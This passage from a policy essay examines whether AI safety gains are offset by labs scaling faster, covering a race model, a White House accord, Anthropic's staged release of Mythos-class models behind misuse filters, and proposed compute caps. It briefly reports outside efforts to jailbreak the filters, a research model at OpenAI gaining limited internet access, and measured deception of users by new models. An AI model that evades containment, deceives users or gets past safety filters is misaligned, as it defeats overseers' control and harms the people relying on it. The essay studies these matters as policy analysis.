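| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If the labs had kept 50 per cent of their compute in research, Gan's equations would put the risk at about 65 per cent with a tenth of compute going to safety and about 46 per cent with a quarter. The rebound is therefore about a quarter in both cases. Five times as much compute for safety does not produce five times as much learning, because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. In the bottom row, labs put three quarters of their compute into research and a quarter into safety, which leaves nothing for customers. No real company would do that, but Gan's labs earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose nothing by not serving them.

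The labs sometimes slow down when safety research becomes more productive. If it is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, they race flat out, with 95 per cent of compute in research, and the risk is 89 per cent. Raising productivity to the baseline would lower the risk to 81 per cent if they kept racing at that pace. Instead they cut research to 50 per cent of compute, because they now learn enough from a month of delay to justify the lost ground, and the risk falls to 75 per cent. The rebound is therefore roughly minus 80 per cent.

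### When one lab slows down alone

If one of the three labs follows the common rule alone and cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three labs follow the rule, the chance falls to 6 per cent. One lab acting alone therefore achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would.

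| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow a little because they now compete mainly with each other. The restrained lab arrives years late and has almost no chance of the prize, so each rival wins about half the time. A month's head start is then worth about 2.3 per cent of a rival's payoff instead of 2.5. If the prize were smaller compared with what each lab keeps anyway, the rivals would react to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

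A promise by all three labs to follow the common rule would not last without enforcement. At the slow pace the rule sets, another month of delay cuts the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 per cent. A racing lab needs a cut of 8.3 per cent to make the delay worthwhile, so each lab would gain by secretly speeding up again.

Gan finds that the labs would slow down without a rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would work from the same knowledge and reach new capabilities at the same time, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also add to the danger from every lab's models, so each would take the whole danger into account and slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, which gives them back part of the head start, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

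### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the name Trump had adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

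- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

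Each layer has the content of a safeguard requirement, but nobody can enforce it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump talked of a committee of about ten people and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The text leaves open that Congress may later turn the four steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

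The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop, so in Gan's model each lab's hurdle stays at 8.3 per cent and the race does not slow. The audits can still make AI safer. Gan's figures suggest that if the accord led every lab to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, the risk would drop from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If it made safety research more productive, the labs' response would offset between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Making the four layers compulsory would not slow the race, because a lab could comply with all of them and still develop as fast as it liked.

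That conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits can act only through safety research. He does not model whether auditors catch faults that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. An audit could also slow down a company that had to fix each fault before training its next model, but Gan's labs face no such condition. His result applies to the accord as signed, but not to a stricter version that made further training depend on passing an audit.

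Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that reducing the risks also takes legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics", as Duball notes. A common rule on speed would change those dynamics, but it might conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals. Gan reports that lawyers have already raised this concern about the accord's provision for regular meetings on safety standards.

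### How far the results depend on the inputs

Gan calls his numbers illustrative. He assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, calculated that a month of delay is worth 8.3 per cent at that speed, and then chose κ, the effect of a head start on the odds, to make the hurdle equal that figure. Because he did not estimate the strength of the race from company data, the hurdle only restates his assumption about speed and is not evidence that real companies are racing. It does show how strong the incentive to win must be if they race this fast while facing a danger this large.

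Small changes to the contest have a large effect on the race, but the risk under the common rule stays at about 6 per cent in every row.

| Change | Research share in the race | Takeoff period | Risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start counts twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
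| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With more labs, each one goes faster because it bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. In these rows, Gan holds the industry's total danger at any given speed constant as the number of labs changes, which isolates the effect on incentives. If each additional lab added its own danger, every lab could end up going slower, but the total risk still rises in his cases of one to five labs.

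The assumed danger matters as much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below a chance of about 12 per cent, Gan finds no value of κ that makes the labs choose 50 per cent research, because impatience and the shared danger push them past that speed even without the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates are for AI in general and Gan's figure is for an all-out race.

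His calibration also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. If he keeps the original κ instead of refitting it, labs with a 9- or 12-month takeoff period race as fast as they can, and labs with a 36-month period spend a third of their compute on research.

In all of these variations where Gan finds a race, it is faster and more dangerous than the common rule. The size of the rebound has much weaker support, because Gan calculates it only for a few improvements on one baseline, and it turns negative below that baseline. The 26 to 34 per cent figure illustrates how a race can use up part of a safety gain, but a forecast for real companies would need better inputs.

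### Earlier models of technology races

Economists and political scientists had modelled AI races for about a decade before Gan. In a 2016 model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how the value of being first can lead developers to neglect safety. Later work studied how that incentive changes with the price of computing power, the rivals' hostility and their relative positions in the race.

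Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Their title refers to the safety tax, the extra cost of deploying an AI system that shares human values rather than an equivalent one that does not. In their model

odds of no disaster = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

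*A* and *B* are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as the system gets better.

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 per cent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 per cent. For identical developers, a higher price for compute therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is smaller, the developers' cuts to safety make a disaster more likely.

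A small subsidy for one developer can increase the danger by intensifying the race. A large enough one makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals cannot keep up and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues do not calculate a rebound, but developers in their model decide how much to spend on safety, which Gan leaves out.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe do find backfire in their preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology, such as an autonomous weapon. Each can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker one that it understands better, or wait and learn more. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster, nothing if it wins, and an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity, if its rival wins.

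In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use the weaker version. If safety research lowers that chance to 16 per cent, both states immediately use the most powerful version they can build. Given the example's other inputs, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent.

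In the model by Stafford and colleagues, greater enmity makes this kind of backfire less likely. States that badly want to win are already using their most powerful versions, so safety research makes those versions safer without leading states to use more powerful ones. Trammell suggested that a race might make compensation worse. In this model, fierce rivalry increases the danger but leaves less restraint for safety work to erode, which supports the commenter who told Trammell that compensation requires developers to be holding back.

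*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) supports Gan's finding about head starts with a related model. In it, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. Letting rivals see each other's capabilities can reduce the danger if they find they are far apart and increase it if they find they are close.

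### Why Gan finds a partial rebound

In Trammell's model, safety work can raise the total risk, while in Gan's, the labs' response offsets between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. The rebound is smaller in Gan's model because the two models differ in what a developer can do with a safety gain and in when the safety work happens, not because of rivalry.

In Trammell's model, a developer can respond to safer steps in capability by taking many more of them, each with the same reward. The labs in Gan's model all stop at the same capability, so a safer lab can only get there sooner, and diminishing returns soon limit how much sooner. Raising research from 50 to 61 per cent of compute shortens the race by only about five weeks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a small safety gain can be enough to make states switch from a weak version of a weapon to a powerful one.

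In Trammell's model, safety work is also complete before the developer chooses. In Gan's, labs build up safety knowledge as they go, so a lab that speeds up reaches the dangerous stages knowing less. More productive safety research leaves less danger for a month of delay to remove, but it also lets the lab learn more in that month. At racing speed these effects nearly cancel, so a 10 per cent improvement in safety research lowers the value of a month's delay by only 2 per cent, and the labs speed up slightly.

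At the slow pace of the common rule, making safety research 1.25 times as productive lowers the value of a month by 33 per cent. The best common rule therefore raises the research share almost fourfold, from 0.06 to 0.22 per cent, and the risk still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent.

Gan's partial rebound comes only from labs moving faster. He stops counting the danger once a lab reaches the final level of capability, so his labs cannot use safer methods to go on to still more powerful systems. He also fixes the share of compute each lab spends on safety, so a lab cannot respond to better outside safety research by doing less of its own. A real company could do both, so its total rebound could be larger than a third.

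## What the record of AI companies shows so far

In Gan's equations, labs use part of a safety gain to move faster. Real companies also improve their safeguards and then build more powerful systems, but that sequence proves little by itself. The companies were already growing before the safeguards improved, and one that trains a larger model after hiring more safety staff may just have received its new chips. A rise in scale is evidence of a rebound only if it follows a safety gain and there is some reason to think it would have been smaller or later without that gain.

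The best evidence comes from cases where a company holds a system back, names the protection it is waiting for, and releases it once that protection is in place. These cases are more convincing if the company named the protection before deciding to release the system, because a company that has already decided has an incentive to credit its safety team.

### Promises to wait for safeguards

In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that describe how they plan to manage risk as their models become more capable. A framework may contain an if-then commitment, which requires the company to have certain protections before it continues if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. In earlier versions of its framework, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up or deploying its systems near such a point until it had adequate safety measures,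 according to PC Gamer.

When a company promises not to scale past a certain point until its protections are good enough, better protections allow more scale by design. If the company kept its promise and judged its protections strictly, the risk would stay near the level its framework tolerates, however good the protections became. But if the protections are ready before the model is, the company never has to wait, and better protections lower the risk.

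Anthropic has since dropped its core commitment to pause. According to PC Gamer, the company saw no point in pausing while its rivals kept going. The change should make a rebound smaller, because there is less restraint to offset, but it does not make anyone safer.

### The release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, its accompanying safety document, that it was not offering the model to everyone because its capabilities had increased so much. It gave access only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

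In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it planned to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale" once it had safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It intended to try the safeguards first on a less risky model from its Opus series.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, calling the new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, with added filters. These are separate AI systems that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When they find one, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

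Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the filters, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic wrote that it accepted filters that blocked too much so that it could release Fable safely as soon as possible. It used the improvement in safeguards to allow a wider release almost immediately.

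Two days later, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day.

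| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic judged its safeguards too weak for a general release | About 150 organisations |
| 9 June | New filters | The public, through Fable 5 |
| 11 June | US export controls | Nobody at first, then some American operators of critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | Stricter filter for cyberattacks | The public again |

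This is the clearest case so far of a safety gain leading to larger scale. In April Anthropic stated its condition for releasing the model more widely, and in June it released it when it considered the condition met. Later events are harder to dismiss as publicity, because the government imposed the restriction. But the government may have had other reasons for lifting it, since cybersecurity experts had been pressing for that.

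Without the filters, Anthropic might still have released the model later. Its chief executive has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to wait once a rival released an equally capable product. No such rival existed in June, at least by Anthropic's measurements. The company reported that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every test, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The filters therefore probably brought the release forward by months.

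This rebound is undefined as a percentage. Use started from zero, as it did with Savery's engine, so the expected saving was also zero, and the rebound formula divides by the expected saving.

The sequence may repeat. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page about a later version, still warns of the risks of offering such models to everyone. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improved.

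### Failures per request and in total

A wider release need not cause more harm if the failure rate falls far enough. Checking this requires the failure rate and the number of uses at two dates. In its June announcement, Anthropic reported how often its filters intervened during ordinary use, but not how often dangerous requests got through or how many sessions there were.

The closest available figures come from different sources. The July filter fails in less than 1 per cent of attempts with the method that Amazon's researchers found, and Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. As an illustration, if all of them used a model like Fable 5 and one in a million tried this method once a week, there would be 700 attempts a week. All of them would succeed if the filter never caught the method, compared with fewer than 7 under the July filter.

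Attempts would have to grow a hundredfold, to 70,000 a week, for the number of successes to return to 700. New users alone could not produce that growth, because everyone on Earth would be using the model before the number of users had grown twelvefold, but a few people with automated tools could. Anthropic's tests used a program that attacked the model over 400 turns and started again whenever a filter blocked it. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

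The total number of failures from this method almost certainly fell compared with what the June version would have allowed, but rose from zero to a small number compared with April, when the public had no access. Anthropic adds that the rare answers that get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99 per cent figure is for a method the company already knew about, and does not cover methods that nobody has reported.

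### Longer runs without supervision

AI companies can also increase scale by letting their systems work alone for longer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and correcting the errors. If a company added an automatic check on each step and then stopped asking users to approve the steps, agents could run for days instead of minutes, which would be a rebound in running time.

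Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model, according to Anthropic, and Mythos 5 spent over a week on a largely autonomous genetics project. Anthropic presented this as an advance in capability and did not attribute it to an automatic check. Anthropic's tests found about as much misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, in the new models as in Opus 4.8.

If the rate of misbehaviour per hour has stayed the same, longer runs add risk without any safety gain to offset it. An agent that does something harmful once in every 1,000 hours has a 0.8 per cent chance of doing so in an eight-hour run and about 16 per cent in a week. Anthropic's tests do not measure misbehaviour per hour, so these numbers are only an example. In the fuel comparison, this is like driving further in the same car, which is growth in scale but not evidence of a rebound.

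### Pauses and delays

OpenAI reported in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then, it has run frontier training without live internet access and kept testing the containment with its strongest models. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

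Whether the restart was a rebound depends on what it is compared with. The new containment let the affected training resume, so scale rose from zero relative to the pause. The middle of September is a better baseline, because OpenAI never planned to stop for good. Compared with then, OpenAI was doing the same kind of work with better protection, so the danger per day had fallen without any known increase in scale. The episode shows that a safety failure can hold up training at a leading company, at least for 11 days.

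Anthropic had also slowed down temporarily around the end of August. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. He said companies also needed to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing. A pause that ends without new protections is not evidence of how companies respond to safety gains, because safety has not improved.

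On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, from November to January. He explained that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft than it had at the time, as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, also reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to work that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

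Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race, but the effect on dangerous capabilities may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan used, ran the delay through its own forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. By that estimate, a 42-day delay in one stage set the work back overall by about 5 to 7 per cent of that time, because Anthropic did not stop its other research.

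Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and was now using its compute for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement this public.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to a car that slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff.

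Forecasters are less dismissive of this measure. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

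These estimates suggest that any rebound in the speed of development would be small, because fear of a catastrophe is holding Anthropic back by only days or weeks. If better safety work removed every reason for the six-week delay, the company would reach dangerous capabilities only a few days earlier. The decision not to offer Mythos to the public was a stronger restriction, and the response was correspondingly large when Anthropic lifted it.

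### A race in the laboratory

An experiment can show what a developer would have done under a different level of danger, which company records cannot. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

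The race ran for at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they were tied. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

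The rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player earns more by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the players do best if both play safe. But if the rival always takes risks, a player still earns more by always taking them too than by always playing safe, slightly more in one case and much more in the other.

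Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted more safe choices at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. Participants often took risks even at 90 per cent. People who were more willing to gamble in a separate task were no more likely to develop unsafely.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. After a round in which both had played safe, the odds fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. The evidence for this second effect is weak, because the effect loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. It also appears to reverse for players who had just taken a risk. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns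 only after their predictions had failed, and they caution that the results show associations, not causes.

Lowering the maximum risk from 90 to 60 per cent makes each unsafe choice a third less risky. Trammell's developer would have responded by choosing unsafe development more often, but the players did not, so they kept the whole safety gain and the rebound was about zero. This may not carry over to AI companies. The players risked only their own winnings, while a catastrophe would harm everyone, and a short game with small payments leaves little room for the investments and plans that make up a real race. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whose choices differed more from those of the other two groups. A large enough safety gain might therefore produce some rebound even in this game.

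### Other reasons for growth

No one has published a direct estimate of the rebound in AI risk. Gan's figure of 26 to 34 per cent comes from assumed inputs, the players in the laboratory experiments were not AI companies, and the Mythos release indicates the direction of the rebound but not its size. An estimate would also have to separate the response to safety from the effects of ordinary demand, cheaper compute and competition, which were all increasing the scale of AI at the same time.

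Ordinary demand explains much of the growth in use. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers. But demand does not explain the timing of the Mythos release, because businesses would have paid for the model in April too. The filters determined when Fable 5 became available, after which demand determined how many people used it.

Compute also limited access to the model. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as for the preview, although the price was still twice that of Opus 4.8 (Nolan, 2026). It planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it once the company had enough computing capacity. When a lack of chips limits use, a better filter does not increase use, so its whole safety gain remains. New data centres increase the scale of use whether or not filters improve, and AI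 companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them.

Competition is the strongest explanation for the speed of AI development. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

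Another comment on StanislavKrym's post gives an example of how a worried company can still decide to race. Suppose it believes there is an 80 per cent chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. By its estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Such a company does not need a safety gain to speed up, although each gain may make it more confident in its 80 per cent estimate.

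Safety work can also increase scale through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that other companies then became more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top. It lowers the rate of harm across the industry if rivals copy the practice, but the new employees also help Anthropic stay ahead, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into two races, one for safer practices and one for superintelligence. Neither estimates how much faster the race has become.

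On this evidence, safeguards have visibly affected how widely a company offers a finished model, but there is little sign that they affect how fast it develops the next one. Anthropic's pause on general releases could provide a better test. If the company published how many requests it received and how many dangerous ones got past its filters, both before and after the next release, outsiders could calculate how much of the improvement in filtering the wider release had offset.

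## What a cap on AI could limit: compute, capability or risk

Safeguard requirements don't limit scale, so a government that wanted to stop AI companies from offsetting their safety gains by scaling up would have to limit something else. In July, employees of the companies asked for tools to "pace" frontier development, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". A carbon regulator can count tons, but an AI regulator would have to choose what to limit. It could limit compute, which officials can measure but which is only loosely connected to harm. It could also limit how capable models are, how fast they improve, or the probability of a catastrophe, which is the risk itself but which no instrument measures.

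### Permits for compute

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can check compute by examining operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have much of it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that regulators can measure compute before there is a finished model to test. It also argues for clear accounting rules, since the total for a training run is larger if it includes, for example, failed experiments and the compute that another company used to produce the training data.

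The European Union's AI Act uses compute to decide which models fall under stricter rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is not a cap, because it doesn't limit how many such models companies train or how large they make them.

Christoph's tradable permits would add a cap on high-stakes training runs. The regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes and auction the permits for each period. Inspectors would audit runs at random, and penalties would escalate. The revenue could pay for auditors in countries that have none. Christoph wants compliance to cost companies less than evasion.

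He warns that a company could split a large run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. The scheme also covers only training, so a company could train one model and then run many more copies of it. Trading could concentrate compute in one huge training run, which may be far more dangerous than many small ones, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Suppose the danger of a run grows with the square of its size. Ten companies that each use 10 units of compute create a total danger of 10 × 10², or 1,000. If one of them buys all the permits for a single run of 100 units, the danger is 10,000 under the same cap.

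### Permits weighted by safeguards

Christoph's discount for safer developers is a risk weight, the number of permits a company needs for each unit of compute, which depends on independent evaluations of its safeguards. This rewards safety work, which a plain compute cap does not. But it has the same problem as a rate standard, because a company that lowers its risk per unit of compute may use more compute.

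Suppose a company has 100 permits and a weight of 1, so it can use 100 units of compute. We set its initial total risk at 100. The company then adds a safeguard, the evaluators halve its weight, and the same permits cover 200 units. The table shows the total risk if risk is proportional to compute and the company uses every permit.

| Real cut in risk per unit of compute | Total risk if permits ignore safeguards | Total risk if the weight is halved |
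|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 160 |
| None | 100 | 200 |

If the safeguard really halves the danger, the weighted permits hold total risk at 100, and the company uses its whole safety gain to double its compute. If the safeguard cuts the danger by only a fifth, doubling compute raises total risk to 160. With compute unchanged, that safeguard would have cut risk by 20. Risk instead rises by 60, which is 80 worse than expected, so the rebound is 400 per cent.

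A regulator could leave a margin for error by lowering the weight less than the evaluators recommend. With a weight of 0.75, the company could use 133 units. Total risk would then be about 67 if the safeguard halved the danger and 107 if it reduced the danger by a fifth. Christoph points out that bank regulators face similar problems when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. A bank gains if its loans look safer than they are, just as an AI developer would gain from an evaluation that overrated its safeguards.

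*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits to get companies to run their models with fewer calculations, which would reduce emissions and help universities and small companies compete. It describes two usual ways of giving out free permits. Under grandfathering, each company gets a shrinking fraction of its past total. Under benchmarking, which is more common, it gets permits in proportion to its current output, as in China's carbon market. Because permits grow with output, benchmarking would reduce the compute used for each chatbot answer without limiting the number of answers.

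### Better algorithms loosen the cap

Developers can also get more capability from the same compute by improving their algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is equivalent to almost tripling the available compute each year.

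At that pace, 100 units of compute would achieve as much after one year as 283 units do today, and as much after two years as 800 do today. To keep the permitted capability constant, the regulator would have to lower a cap of 100 units to about 35 after one year, 12.5 after two and 4.4 after three. That is a fall of about 65 per cent a year, whereas the EU's carbon cap falls each year by 4.3 per cent of a fixed amount. This is why some proposals for limits on compute let the regulator lower the cap over time.

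A more efficient algorithm raises the amount of harm that a cap on compute permits, because the danger comes from what the compute achieves. A cap on petrol does not have this problem, because a litre releases the same carbon dioxide however efficient the engine is.

The regulator would also have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. AI systems now do part of the research, so progress may be faster than it was before 2023. In August IFP, an American policy think tank, found mixed evidence of such a speed-up. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier ones, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. A schedule set years in advance could turn out far too loose or needlessly strict.

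### Limits on how companies divide their compute

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a government could slow algorithmic progress by limiting the compute that goes into research. This is part of a plan from August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It offers the US government four options:

- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for open safety research
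- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate

The project suggests starting with the simplest option and moving to better ones that are harder to carry out. It would adopt the minimum shares or the rule on older models, but not both.

During the pause, the government could order companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, because any other use would break the rule. Companies could still prepare training data for later and make existing models cheaper to run. The project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

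Under the minimum shares, a company might have to spend 70 per cent of its compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would have to check the figures and watch for disguised research, such as a customer generating training data and selling it back. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

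Safety research is harder to police, because work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models both safer and more useful. The project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its rivals. But companies that must publish everything may not want to test safety methods on their best code, so the research could become less relevant to their real systems. The project would start with a share of about 5 per cent, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the rules worked.

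*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15 per cent of their compute for capability research. The cap would cover any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Companies would log every job on their chips, publish how they divided their compute and let an independent auditor verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve one another. They think a year's delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

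A limit on the share of compute used for capability research is a rate limit, so the permitted amount grows with the company's total compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research before the cap. Cutting that to 15 per cent reduces research compute by more than three quarters. But research compute returns to its old level in about two years if the company's total compute doubles every year, or in about one year if it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes.

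Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a version with a fixed denominator, in which a company could spend no more on AI research than 10 per cent of what it was spending on compute at the end of 2026. The fixed denominator makes this a cap, just as a fuel standard becomes a cap when the regulator divides emissions by a past year's sales. Better algorithms would still loosen the cap.

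The minimum share for customers would also spread existing models more widely. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example had to raise customers' share of its compute from 19 to 70 per cent, it could serve almost four times as much use, but it would develop new models more slowly. That trade-off is good if the main danger is losing control of a future system, but worse if it is people misusing present systems.

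### Speed limits

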